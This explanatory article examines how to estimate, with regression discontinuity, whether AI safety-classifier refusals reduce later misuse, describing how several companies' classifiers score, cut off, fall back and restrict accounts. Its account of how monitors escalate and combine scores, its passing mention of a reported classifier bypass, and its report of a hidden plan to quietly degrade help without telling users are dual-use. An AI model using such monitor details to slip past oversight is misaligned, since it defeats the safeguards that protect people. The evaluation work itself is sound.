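# Estimating the effect of AI refusals on later misuse from safety-classifier score cutoffs

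## How deployed safety classifiers use score cutoffs

A safety classifier is a model that gives a prompt, or a whole exchange between a user and an AI system, a numerical score for how likely it is to break a safety rule. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots because a chatbot's training does not prevent every dangerous answer. The company sets a cutoff, and when a score passes it, the system takes some action, called an intervention. It may refuse to answer, or it may fall back, which means that a less capable model answers instead. Some systems warn the user, restrict the account or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

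Researchers know little about what people do after one of these interventions. A refused user may drop the idea, reword the request, or take it to another chatbot or a search engine. If most people with bad intentions go elsewhere, counting refusals overstates the harm they prevent.

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an intervention when a fixed cutoff determines who gets it. The analyst compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, because the two groups should differ in little except whether they received the intervention. The standard example is a scholarship awarded to students who score above a certain exam mark. A safety score could be used in the same way if a single cutoff determined how each case was treated. Deployed systems are more complicated, and whether the method can work depends on the details of how they use scores.

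### Blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model

When a chatbot tells a user that it cannot help with a request, the message may come from a classifier block or from a refusal by the model itself. The classifier is a separate program that scores an exchange and blocks it if the score passes a cutoff. A refusal by the model is ordinary output that training has made likely for certain requests, and it involves no score or cutoff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the two as separate layers of defence, alongside later analysis of misuse patterns.

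Regression discontinuity can use only the classifier's block, because the model's own refusals have no score cutoff. But the model refuses some requests on both sides of the classifier's cutoff, so some users just below it get no help either. This shrinks the contrast the analyst wants to measure.

Logs do not always distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that both return the same stop reason, "refusal". A separate field names the category of classifier that fired, but it can be empty. An analyst who kept only the stop reason would be unable to separate the two mechanisms.

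*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports how a chatbot handled 720 harmful test prompts with and without a filter called Jev. Without the filter, the chatbot answered 527 of them (73.2%). When the filter blocked every prompt that scored above 0.50, the chatbot answered 17 (2.4%). The study counted filter blocks and chatbot refusals separately, and on a set of harmless prompts, most of the refusals came from the filter. The count contained an error because a keyword search for refusals had wrongly included a harmless reply.

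### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

The most detailed public account of a production system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Checking every exchange with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute, so the system runs a light check on every exchange and a thorough check on a small share of them.

The low-compute check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, which requires almost no extra compute because the model has already produced them. The result is a logit, a score on the log-odds scale, where zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful and higher values mean higher odds. A single unusual token could raise the score without good reason, so the system smooths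 the score with a moving average that gives recent tokens the most weight.

When the smoothed score passes the probe's cutoff, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. This classifier reads the response in the context of the prompt. Escalation by itself changes nothing for the user. The system then combines the two scores:

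z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system flags the exchange if the combined score passes another cutoff. The probe selects which exchanges go to the larger model, and its score also carries slightly more than half the weight in the final decision.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges were flagged. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38% of production traffic.

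Sources differ on what the 0.05% measures. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of production queries that the system refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two figures would be close if nearly all traffic were harmless. Neither shows how many of the flagged users meant harm, which researchers studying misuse need to know.

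In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoff so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Choosing a cutoff this way helps with regression discontinuity, because there is no reason to expect a cutoff that keeps false alarms at a tolerable level to coincide with a natural break in what users want or how they behave.

#### The score as a running maximum

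The system scores an exchange repeatedly while the response is being written, and a single flag blocks everything after it. What counts is therefore the highest score so far, not the last score or the average. If z_t is the score at token t and c is the cutoff, the block comes at the first t for which

max(z_1, …, z_t) ≥ c

Long responses have more chances to cross than short ones, so the length of an answer partly decides who gets the intervention.

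A block cuts the response off, so nobody learns how high its score would have gone. A response that would have climbed far past the cutoff and one that would have barely reached it both stop at the first crossing. Because a smoothed score tends to move in small steps, both may be logged with a value slightly above c. Responses logged just below c ran to completion, so their logged scores are their true peaks. An analyst who compared the two sides would therefore be comparing near misses with a mixture that includes some of the most dangerous requests in the data.

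A score based on the prompt alone, before any output, avoids the problem because the block cannot affect it. The exchange classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested produce this kind of assessment before they start evaluating the response. A shadow deployment blocks nobody, so it scores each response to the end. Researchers cannot use its scores to estimate how a block affects users, but they could use them to measure how much the live scores pile up above the cutoff.

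The escalation step creates a milder complication. Exchanges that don't pass the probe's cutoff never get a combined score, so the comparison omits them. However, the same exclusion rule applies on both sides of the final cutoff.

### Claude's fallbacks in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with unusually broad classifiers. When these classifiers flagged a request about offensive cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead, with a notice to the user. Another classifier screened for attempts to extract the model's reasoning (distillation).

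Anthropic meant to keep one further safeguard hidden from users. The software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted its description from the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, Anthropic would limit the quality of Fable 5's help, for example by modifying the prompt or altering the model's activations, without switching to another model or telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it changed the policy within about a day so that such requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* dates the change to the Wednesday evening after the Tuesday launch.

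In a study of user behaviour, the hidden and visible versions are different interventions because users can react to being flagged only if they see a notice. Users who get a worse answer without one may conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

#### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its cutoffs so that the classifiers also catch requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe pass, so fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Understanding AI, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch.

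The margin changed over the summer. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked a specific bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

In another post after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do legitimately. They should allow benign work, such as patching and debugging. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, falls between these. Anthropic expects many of these low-risk requests to go through but still blocks a large fraction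 of them as part of the margin.

If the margin works as intended, most people whose requests score just past the cutoff are students, programmers and security staff rather than attackers. A jump in behaviour at the cutoff would therefore mainly reflect how these people respond to a refusal or a fallback.

The biology safeguards changed most. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or symptoms, while dual-use requests in fields such as virology and toxicology go to Opus 5.

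An analyst could not pool biology scores from July and September as if they came from the same classifier, because the retrained classifier can give the same prompt a different score. A user who would have been just above the cutoff in July may be far from it in September.

#### What happens to a flagged request

The categories of request that classifiers flag, and what happens to flagged requests, now depend on the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists cybersecurity, biology, distillation and a narrow set of frontier model development tasks for Fable 5 and 5.1. Flagged biology requests may go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 have their own classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5, unlike Opus 5, falls back to another model for dual-use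 biology requests, and that both models block distillation attempts rather than passing them to another model.

In the Claude apps, the fallback model re-runs the flagged request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the fallback model unless the user switches back, so one flagged request can affect many later answers. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

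The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so a user can cross the cutoff because of text that somebody else wrote. This makes the score a less reliable measure of the user's intent, but it may help the comparison near the cutoff, because chance then partly determines which side a user falls on.

Account history may also matter. Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives for the Opus models, but it doesn't specify the signals or how they affect the decision. It also runs verification programmes that give approved security and life-science organisations less restricted access. Two people who send the same words may therefore be treated differently. If the trust signals move the cutoff and the log records each account's cutoff, an analyst can measure every score as a distance from it.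 Without that record, refusals will not appear to start at a single score.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use Claude through the API receive a refusal as a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category and a short explanation. The request falls back to a weaker model only if the developer has configured a fallback. The same score can therefore produce a refusal in one company's product and an answer from a weaker model in another's. After a server-side fallback, later requests in the conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

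Developers also pay for some refusals. In June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic did not charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, Anthropic had started charging for these refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to circumvent its safeguards. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. Cybersecurity refusals before any output are still free. Anthropic charges in every category when a classifier blocks a response partway through.

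The charge is probably trivial for someone asking one question, but it is part of the intervention for someone sending thousands of automated requests. If a study compared cybersecurity refusals with biology refusals after the change, one kind would be free and the other would carry a charge.

### Repeated high-risk requests at OpenAI

OpenAI bases some of its strongest responses on a pattern of requests. According to its developer guide, it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk level and watches for organisations (the businesses or developers that hold the accounts) that repeatedly reach the high levels. It sends these organisations an error and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

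OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for one end user, to each request. This lets OpenAI act against that user without affecting the organisation's other users, who may number in the thousands and have mostly done nothing risky. As a mild measure, OpenAI may delay the start of a response while it runs additional checks, and it withholds the response if they fail. When it is highly certain of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

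The guide doesn't specify what level counts as high or how many requests count as repeated. OpenAI could reconstruct both from its own records. But loss of access depends on a quantity that builds up over days, after the organisation has had a warning and a chance to change its behaviour, rather than on the score of a single request.

### Filters that developers adjust

Google and Microsoft let developers who build on their models choose many of the cutoffs. *Safety and content filters*, in the Google Cloud documentation, describes two scores between 0 and 1 for each type of harm, one for how likely the content is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The filter sorts each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high, and the developer picks the level at which blocking begins. Under the default method, either score can trigger a block.

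Google returns the scores to the developer, so this is one of the few systems where someone outside the AI company could try a cutoff study. Such a study would work better with more precise scores, because an analyst could compare requests very close to the cutoff. According to the documentation, scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output includes a score of 0.95422274. If scores are rounded to one decimal place, there are only eleven possible values, and the requests scored just above and just below the cutoff may be quite different. Google does not update these filters for a model version it has already released, so the scores should keep their meaning for as long as that version runs.

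Developers can also use the same family of models through the Gemini API. According to Google's *Safety settings*, blocking there depends on probability alone, and the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply. A blocked request returns an error to the developer, who decides what to show the user.

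Microsoft's filters grade content as safe, low, medium or high in severity for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default cutoff. Any customer can make the filters stricter or more lenient, and can choose another configuration for an individual request. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to have them label content without blocking it. When a filter blocks a request, Microsoft returns an error that identifies the category.

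The guide to Microsoft's current system indicates that developers receive the severity level and a note of whether the filter acted, but no finer score. An outside analyst could compare "low" with "medium" content, but these are two broad classes whose requests are not nearly identical. Enforcement is also incomplete because requests go through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then carries an error message saying that filtering did not happen.

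When developers can adjust the cutoff, a developer of a children's homework app will choose a stricter setting than a developer of horror games, and the two will have different users. Pooling their data would mix the effect of the filter with the differences between those users, so researchers have to make the comparison within one application and one setting.

| System | Score | Cutoff | Intervention | What the user sees |
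|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage design | Weighted sum of probe and classifier logits, updated during the response | Set by Anthropic; 0.05% of queries passed it in the trial | Blocks the rest of the response | Nothing during the shadow deployment; a cut-off response in live use |
| Anthropic's fallbacks for Fable 5 and 5.1, in the Claude apps | Unpublished; covers everything the model reads | Unpublished, with a wide safety margin | An Opus model answers instead | A notice, and a label naming the model |
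| Anthropic's distillation block for Opus 5 and 5.5 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Refusal without fallback | A blocked request |
| OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 requests | Risk level, tracked over repeated requests | Unpublished; usually seven days before access ends | Delay, error, warning email or loss of access | A slow response or an error; the email goes to the organisation |
| Google's filters on Google Cloud | Probability and severity, each from 0 to 1 | A level that the developer chooses | Blocks the content | Whatever the developer's application shows |
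| Microsoft's content filters | One of four severity levels | Medium by default; customers can move it | Blocks the content | Whatever the developer's application shows |

### What would the same user have done otherwise?

A company that runs one of these systems would like to know whether its interventions reduce downstream misuse, meaning harmful use by the same person after the scored request, on the same system or elsewhere. For one refused user, the effect of the refusal is the difference between their later misuse and what it would have been if the system had answered. The outcome that did not happen is called the counterfactual.

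The obvious substitute is to compare refused users with answered users. Write Y(1) for a person's later misuse after a refusal and Y(0) for the same person's later misuse after an answer. With E for an average, the difference between the groups splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) | refused] − E[Y(0) | answered] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | refused] + (E[Y(0) | refused] − E[Y(0) | answered])

The term before the plus sign is the average effect of refusal on the people who were refused, which is what the company wants to estimate. The term in brackets is selection bias, the difference in misuse that would have existed between the groups even if the system had answered everybody.

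Comparing refused users with answered users is likely to give a heavily biased estimate of the effect of refusal, because the classifier's score is meant to pick out the people and requests most likely to lead to harm. Refused users may well go on to misuse AI more than answered users do, even where refusal has made them misuse it less. A more accurate classifier increases this bias, while a wide safety margin reduces it by adding harmless users to the refused group, so its size is hard to guess. Adjusting for the topic of the request or the age of the account would help somewhat, but logs don't record what users intended.

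A randomised experiment, in which the company answers some randomly chosen flagged requests, would remove the bias. But the company would be giving out answers that its own classifier had marked as dangerous, which Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives as a reason to study chat logs instead. It is hard to imagine any company agreeing to such an experiment for the most serious categories, such as biological weapons.

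The fixed cutoff makes it possible to estimate part of the effect without assigning refusals at random. Refused and answered users differ greatly far from the cutoff but should be similar close to it, so the bracketed term should shrink towards zero there, while the intervention still begins at the cutoff. As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply this idea to a chatbot's refusal cutoff. The closest example with real users, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), examined Facebook comments. The closest example for language models is a freeCodeCamp programming tutorial on sending queries to a more expensive model, which uses 50,000 synthetic users.

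## What a jump in behaviour at the cutoff can show

Imagine a chatbot whose safety classifier gives every prompt a score between 0 and 1 before the model responds. The system refuses prompts that score 0.80 or more and answers the rest. The company counts each user once, using the first prompt they send in an episode, and checks whether they send another misuse request within 30 days. Among users whose first prompt scored just below 0.80, 18% do, compared with 10% of those whose first prompt scored just above it. The company would like to conclude that a refusal lowers later misuse by 8 percentage points.

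### The argument and its premises

The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The cutoff decides the intervention: the system refuses everybody at or above 0.80 and nobody below it.
2. Expected later misuse varies smoothly with the score around 0.80, both for users who get a refusal and for users who get an answer.
3. Nothing else that affects later misuse changes at 0.80.

Therefore, the jump in later misuse at 0.80 is the average effect of a refusal on users who score 0.80.

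Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, review the method and call a design sharp when every case receives the intervention that the cutoff assigns to it. (In a fuzzy design, crossing the cutoff only changes the odds.) Write X for the score and c for the cutoff. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a user's later misuse after a refusal and after an answer. The effect at the cutoff is then

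τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c] = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The downward arrow means that x approaches the cutoff from above, and the upward arrow means that it approaches from below. Above the cutoff the system refuses everyone, so the misuse rate the company observes there is the rate with a refusal. Because that rate varies smoothly with x, it approaches its value at 0.80 as x falls to 0.80. The same reasoning from below gives the rate with an answer at the cutoff. Subtracting the rate with an answer from the rate with a refusal gives 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08.

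The score can predict misuse without violating the smoothness premise. Suppose that without refusals, 14% of users would misuse the system again at a score of 0.70, 18% at 0.80 and 22% at 0.90. The method works when the rate rises steadily like this, but it fails if the kind of user changes abruptly at the 0.80 cutoff.

The premise that nothing else changes at 0.80 is part of the smoothness premise, since any other change there could also make later misuse jump. But an analyst checks it differently, by reading the company's code and policies. If the company also starts watching an account more closely once a prompt scores 0.80, it will detect more of refused users' later misuse, and the estimate will mix the effect of refusal with the effect of surveillance.

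Wikipedia has cutoffs that software applies without exception. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that flags edits for volunteer moderators when a damage score passes one of several arbitrary thresholds. Moderators reverted flagged edits more often, but the study did not measure how the editors behaved afterwards.

### Estimating the jump

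The company has few users at 0.799 or 0.801, so it has to use scores further from the cutoff, where the slope affects the comparison. Suppose later misuse rises by 0.4 percentage points for every 0.01 of score on both sides, and users are evenly spread between 0.75 and 0.85. The average rate is then 17% among the answered users in this range and 11% among the refused ones, a difference of 6 points instead of the 8 at the cutoff.

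Local linear regression removes this error. The analyst fits one straight line to the answered users and another to the refused users, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. On each side, the line has the intercept a and slope b that minimise

Σ K((X_i − c)/h) × (Y_i − a − b(X_i − c))²

The estimate is the intercept above the cutoff minus the intercept below it. Here h is the bandwidth, the maximum distance from the cutoff at which users are included, and K is the kernel, which sets their weights. A triangular kernel's weights fall linearly from 1 at the cutoff to 0 at the edge of the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a user who scored 0.81 gets a weight of 0.8 and one who scored 0.84 gets 0.2. A uniform kernel weights all users within the bandwidth equally. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider both kernels reasonable, but advise against fitting a high-order curve to the whole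 range of scores, because such curves swing erratically at the ends of the data and the cutoff is an end for both groups.

A wider bandwidth includes more users but makes a straight line a worse approximation. Standard software picks the bandwidth with the smallest expected squared error, which also removes the temptation to try several and report the most striking result. A precise estimate still needs many users, because the intercept of a fitted line has four times the variance of a plain average when scores are evenly spread and the kernel is uniform. In the invented deployment, a standard error of 1.5 points would require about 4,200 users on each side of the cutoff.

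The ordinary 95% interval would then run from about −10.9 to −5.1 points. That interval treats the straight lines as exactly right, whereas the bandwidth with the smallest squared error accepts some bias in return for more data. Cattaneo and Titiunik calculate roughly that an interval which ignores this bias covers the true effect about 80% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend a robust bias-corrected interval:

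(τ̂ − B̂) ± 1.96 × √(V̂ + Ŵ)

Here τ̂ is the estimate, B̂ is an estimate of its bias, V̂ is the square of the ordinary standard error, and Ŵ allows for the uncertainty in B̂. If B̂ were −0.6 points and the combined standard error were 1.9, the interval would run from −11.1 to −3.7. A simple way to get such an interval is to fit quadratic curves instead of straight lines, using the bandwidth chosen for the straight lines.

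The Facebook study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a similar method. Its running variable was the score from a classifier for violence and incitement. For each user, it took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff. This leaves one score per user, although Facebook may already have acted on an earlier comment that scored further from the cutoff. The study weighted the comments with a triangular kernel and chose the bandwidth by squared error. Slightly different bandwidths gave similar results.

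### Why users near the cutoff should be comparable

Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw formalised the smoothness assumption in a 2001 paper. The assumption concerns only averages and doesn't explain why a particular user's score fell on one side of the cutoff.

Local randomisation is a stronger assumption. It holds that users' scores within a narrow window were assigned as if by lottery, so the score must have no relation to later misuse inside that window. The analyst can then compare averages and use exact tests that work with very few users. To choose the window, Cattaneo and Titiunik describe starting with a wide one, comparing the two sides on characteristics from before the intervention, and shrinking the window until there are no significant differences.

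Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, object that outcomes usually vary with the score even inside a window, and that no window chosen from the data is backed by actual random assignment. Local randomisation is hard to justify for a safety score because the company built the score to predict misuse. In the invented deployment, comparing plain averages on either side of the cutoff, using scores between 0.79 and 0.81, would give an estimate that is off by about 0.4 points. That error is tolerable beside an effect of 8 points, but it grows in proportion to the width of the window.

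Eckles and colleagues instead use random error in the score. They assume that each case has an underlying value U, that the score equals U plus an error whose distribution the analyst knows, and that the error has no bearing on the outcome once U is fixed. Two cases with the same U can then fall on opposite sides of the cutoff because of random error. Nobody observes U, but the estimator weights the cases above and below the cutoff so that their distributions of U nearly match.

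They applied this to data on 11,306 South African patients with HIV, who qualified for immediate treatment if a blood test found fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre. Repeated tests on 553 people in another study showed how much the count varies by chance. Using only that variation, they estimated that immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care at 12 months by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21. Local linear regression gave an estimate of 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25.

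Random error also gives a reason to believe the smoothness premise. The expected outcome at a score z is an average over all the underlying values that could have produced z:

μ(z) = ∫ α(u) p(z | u) dG(u) / ∫ p(z | u) dG(u)

In this formula, α(u) is the expected outcome for people with underlying value u, p(z | u) describes how likely they are to score z, and G is the distribution of u. If p changes gradually with z, μ cannot jump, even if α does.

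A safety score has less obvious noise than a blood test, since the same classifier gives the same text the same score, or nearly so. Some noise comes from how the user happened to word the request, and researchers could measure it by scoring paraphrases. But a practised attacker may phrase a request more carefully than a student would, and then this noise is correlated with later behaviour. Scores for whole exchanges have a better source of randomness, because the model generates its words partly at random, and researchers could measure this variation by generating many responses to one prompt. However, a higher-scoring response may also be more useful to somebody planning harm, so the variation can affect later misuse directly. Eckles and colleagues show that underestimating the noise reduces precision but leaves the inference valid, so an analyst could count as noise only the variation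 that seems accidental.

For a finely graded safety score, smoothness is the assumption to rely on, with measured noise as supporting evidence. Local randomisation is mainly worth considering when the score has only a few values, which leaves few points for fitting lines.

### Scores that strain the premises

#### Scores piled up near 0 and 1

A good classifier scores nearly all prompts near 0 and many of the rest near 1, so few may fall near the 0.80 cutoff. Suppose the invented deployment receives a million first attempts a month and 1,000 of them score between 0.75 and 0.85, half on each side of the cutoff. The standard error is then about 4.4 points and the ordinary interval runs from −16.5 to +0.5, so a month of data would not rule out zero effect. Eight months of data would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

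The analyst could also widen the bandwidth, but the probability scale compresses differences between prompts near its ends. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are close together, although the odds differ about tenfold. On the log-odds scale, which Cunningham and colleagues' system already uses, 0.80 becomes 1.39, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.999 becomes 6.91. Changing the scale keeps everyone on the same side of the cutoff and does not alter the true effect there, but it may allow a straight line to fit over a wider range.

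Popular prompts can cause another kind of pile-up. If thousands of people paste the same text from a forum, they all get the same score. If that score is 0.803, just above the cutoff, the users there will be a different group from those just below. An analyst should search the log for repeated prompts and run the comparison without them.

#### Coarse severity levels

Some systems have no scores close to the cutoff. Microsoft's filters report four levels, and *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a decision tree with three end points, which can produce only three scores.

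If the invented classifier scored in steps of 0.1, the answered users nearest the cutoff would be at 0.7, where 14% misuse the system again. Among the refused users at 0.8, 10% do. The 4-point gap is half the true effect, because users at 0.7 are less likely to misuse the system than users at 0.8 even when neither group is refused.

To recover the missing 4 points, the analyst has to extend the trend from the lower levels up to 0.8. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (Kolesár and Rothe, 2016) proposes intervals that allow for the worst error this could cause, given a limit on how sharply the trend can bend. In the example, the rate rises 4 points between 0.6 and 0.7. If the analyst assumes that the next increase differs from this one by at most 2 points, the rate at 0.8 without refusals would be between 16% and 20%. The effect is then between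 −10 and −6 points, before allowing for sampling error. The 2-point limit has to come from outside knowledge, and with Microsoft's default cutoff at "medium" there would be little to base it on, since only "safe" and "low" lie below.

Kolesár and Rothe also warn against the common shortcut of calculating standard errors as if all cases with the same score formed one cluster. They drew repeated samples from wage data on 170,693 American men and estimated the effect of an imaginary treatment that began at age 40. The true effect was zero, but the clustered 95% intervals included zero as little as 58% of the time. Ordinary intervals did much better as long as the age range was narrow. A newer method, *PLRD* (2025), performed reasonably on five benchmark datasets with discrete test scores, though its formal guarantee covers only continuous scores.

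Rounding scores in the log causes a separate problem. If the system acts on the exact score but the log keeps one decimal, users logged at 0.8 include both some who were answered just under the cutoff and some who were refused just over it. The analyst then has only an imprecise measure of the running variable, the score that decided who was refused. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) found a running variable measured with error in 23% of the regression discontinuity papers it surveyed from leading economics journals. An AI company can avoid this problem by storing its scores at full precision.

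#### Several classifiers with separate cutoffs

A system may run one classifier for cybersecurity and another for biology, and refuse when either score passes its cutoff. It then refuses any prompt above the biology cutoff, whatever the prompt's cybersecurity score. Including such prompts in a study of the cybersecurity cutoff would weaken the contrast between prompts just below and just above it, so the simplest remedy is to study each cutoff only among prompts that the other classifier lets through. This gives two estimates, which is useful if people react differently to the two kinds of refusal.

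To combine two scores into one running variable, an analyst can subtract each cutoff from its score and use the larger difference. But a difference of 0.02 may mean different things for the two classifiers. *Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) offers an estimator that takes several scores at once and works for a treatment region of any shape. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that machine-learned rules often have boundaries in many dimensions. Safety systems are easier to study than most such rules if they base the decision on only one or two logged scores.

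When a score has two cutoffs, the jump at the higher one is the effect of replacing the first action with the second, rather than the effect of the second action compared with doing nothing. Facebook hid comments above one cutoff and deleted those above a higher one, so the jump at the higher cutoff was the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it. If the invented chatbot attached a warning to its answers from 0.60 upwards, the fall of 8 points at 0.80 would be the effect of refusing instead of answering with a warning.

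#### Cutoffs that differ between accounts

Suppose verified security researchers have a cutoff of 0.90 and everyone else has a cutoff of 0.80. If the analyst pools the two groups by distance from the cutoff, the estimate is an average of the effects at the two cutoffs, weighted by the number of users near each. If a refusal lowers later misuse by 2 points among verified users and by 8 points among the others, and a quarter of the users near a cutoff are verified, the pooled estimate is a reduction of 6.5 points. Separate estimates are better when there are enough users, because the pooled estimate doesn't describe either group.

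The system also has to set each account's cutoff before the user sends the prompt. If the prompt could move the cutoff, the distance between the prompt's score and the cutoff would partly reflect how the system reacted to the prompt, and users just above and just below the cutoff might no longer be comparable.

#### The highest score in a conversation

A conversation's highest score shows whether the system ever refused, but summarising the whole conversation by that score can mislead when an early intervention, such as a refusal, changes later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explains why, using a model of a hospital that scores patients twice and sends an alert if either score passes the cutoff. An alert triggered by the first score changes the patient's care, which changes the second score.

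Patients just below the cutoff scored below it both times. The group just above it includes patients whose first score barely set off an alert and whose second score would have gone much higher without treatment. These patients were sicker than those just below, but their highest recorded score is still close to the cutoff. In one of Hait's examples, the alert lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but the comparison shows a risk of 35% just below the cutoff and 36% just above, an apparent rise of 1 point. Neither a narrower bandwidth nor bias correction helps, because the problem is the choice of running variable. A density test, which looks for a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff, would not detect the problem in that example, because the alert raised some later scores and lowered others, and the changes balanced out.

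Refused users may tone down their next request or become more insistent, which could change its score. Hait shows that using the first score recovers the true effect if early and late interventions work equally well. The invented deployment therefore uses first attempts, whose scores no earlier intervention in the episode could have changed.

#### A classifier retrained during the study

A company may well retrain its classifier over eight months. If the reason is unrelated to the users in the study, such as a new policy on what to block, the analyst can estimate the jump separately for each version and average the results. But the two estimates may apply to different people.

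Estimating the effect of a refusal is harder if the company tunes the classifier or the cutoff to the behaviour of the users it is studying, because one user's refusal can then affect the scores of later users. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, address this problem in medicine. They calculate the scores each patient would have received under the earlier versions of the model and cutoff, then compare treated and untreated patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, a clinic adjusted its cutoff after every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and the cutoff rose from 0.10 to about 0.18. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive care visit by 24.0 points, compared with a true effect of 24.7.

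An AI company could do the same if it kept its old classifiers and the original prompts. Re-scoring July's prompts with only September's classifier would not be enough, because the new scores did not determine July's refusals.

### Placebo checks

Nobody can fully test the smoothness premise, because the company never sees what refused users would have done with an answer. But the company can run a placebo check, which repeats the analysis on an outcome that the refusal cannot have affected. A jump in that outcome suggests that the two groups differed for some reason other than the refusal.

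Earlier behaviour is the obvious outcome to check, because a refusal today cannot change what a user did last month. The share of users who sent a misuse request in the 30 days before the scored prompt should therefore not jump at the 0.80 cutoff. If it were 15% just below and 11% just above, half of the apparent effect might be a difference that existed before the refusals. This check does not work for new accounts, which have no history.

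The Facebook study ran this check on the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted. For first-time offenders, deleting a comment reduced that number by 0.117 per user over the next seven days. The estimated jump over the seven days before was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.035, so any earlier difference could explain very little of the fall. The evidence is weaker for repeat offenders. Deletion reduced their number by 0.277 over 28 days, but the interval for the 28 days before extended to −0.128, nearly half the size of the effect. Neither placebo estimate was statistically significant, but when the interval is wide, that is only weak evidence that the groups were similar beforehand. Cattaneo and Titiunik suggest that it may be better to start from the hypothesis that the groups differ and require the data to reject it.

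An outcome measured after the intervention can also serve as a check if the intervention could not have influenced it. Ludwig and Miller studied Head Start, a US social services programme, by comparing counties on either side of a poverty cutoff that decided which counties got help applying for funds. They found no jump at the cutoff in child deaths from causes that the programme could not have affected. Similar outcomes are hard to find for a chatbot, because a refusal may change how much a person uses it for any purpose.

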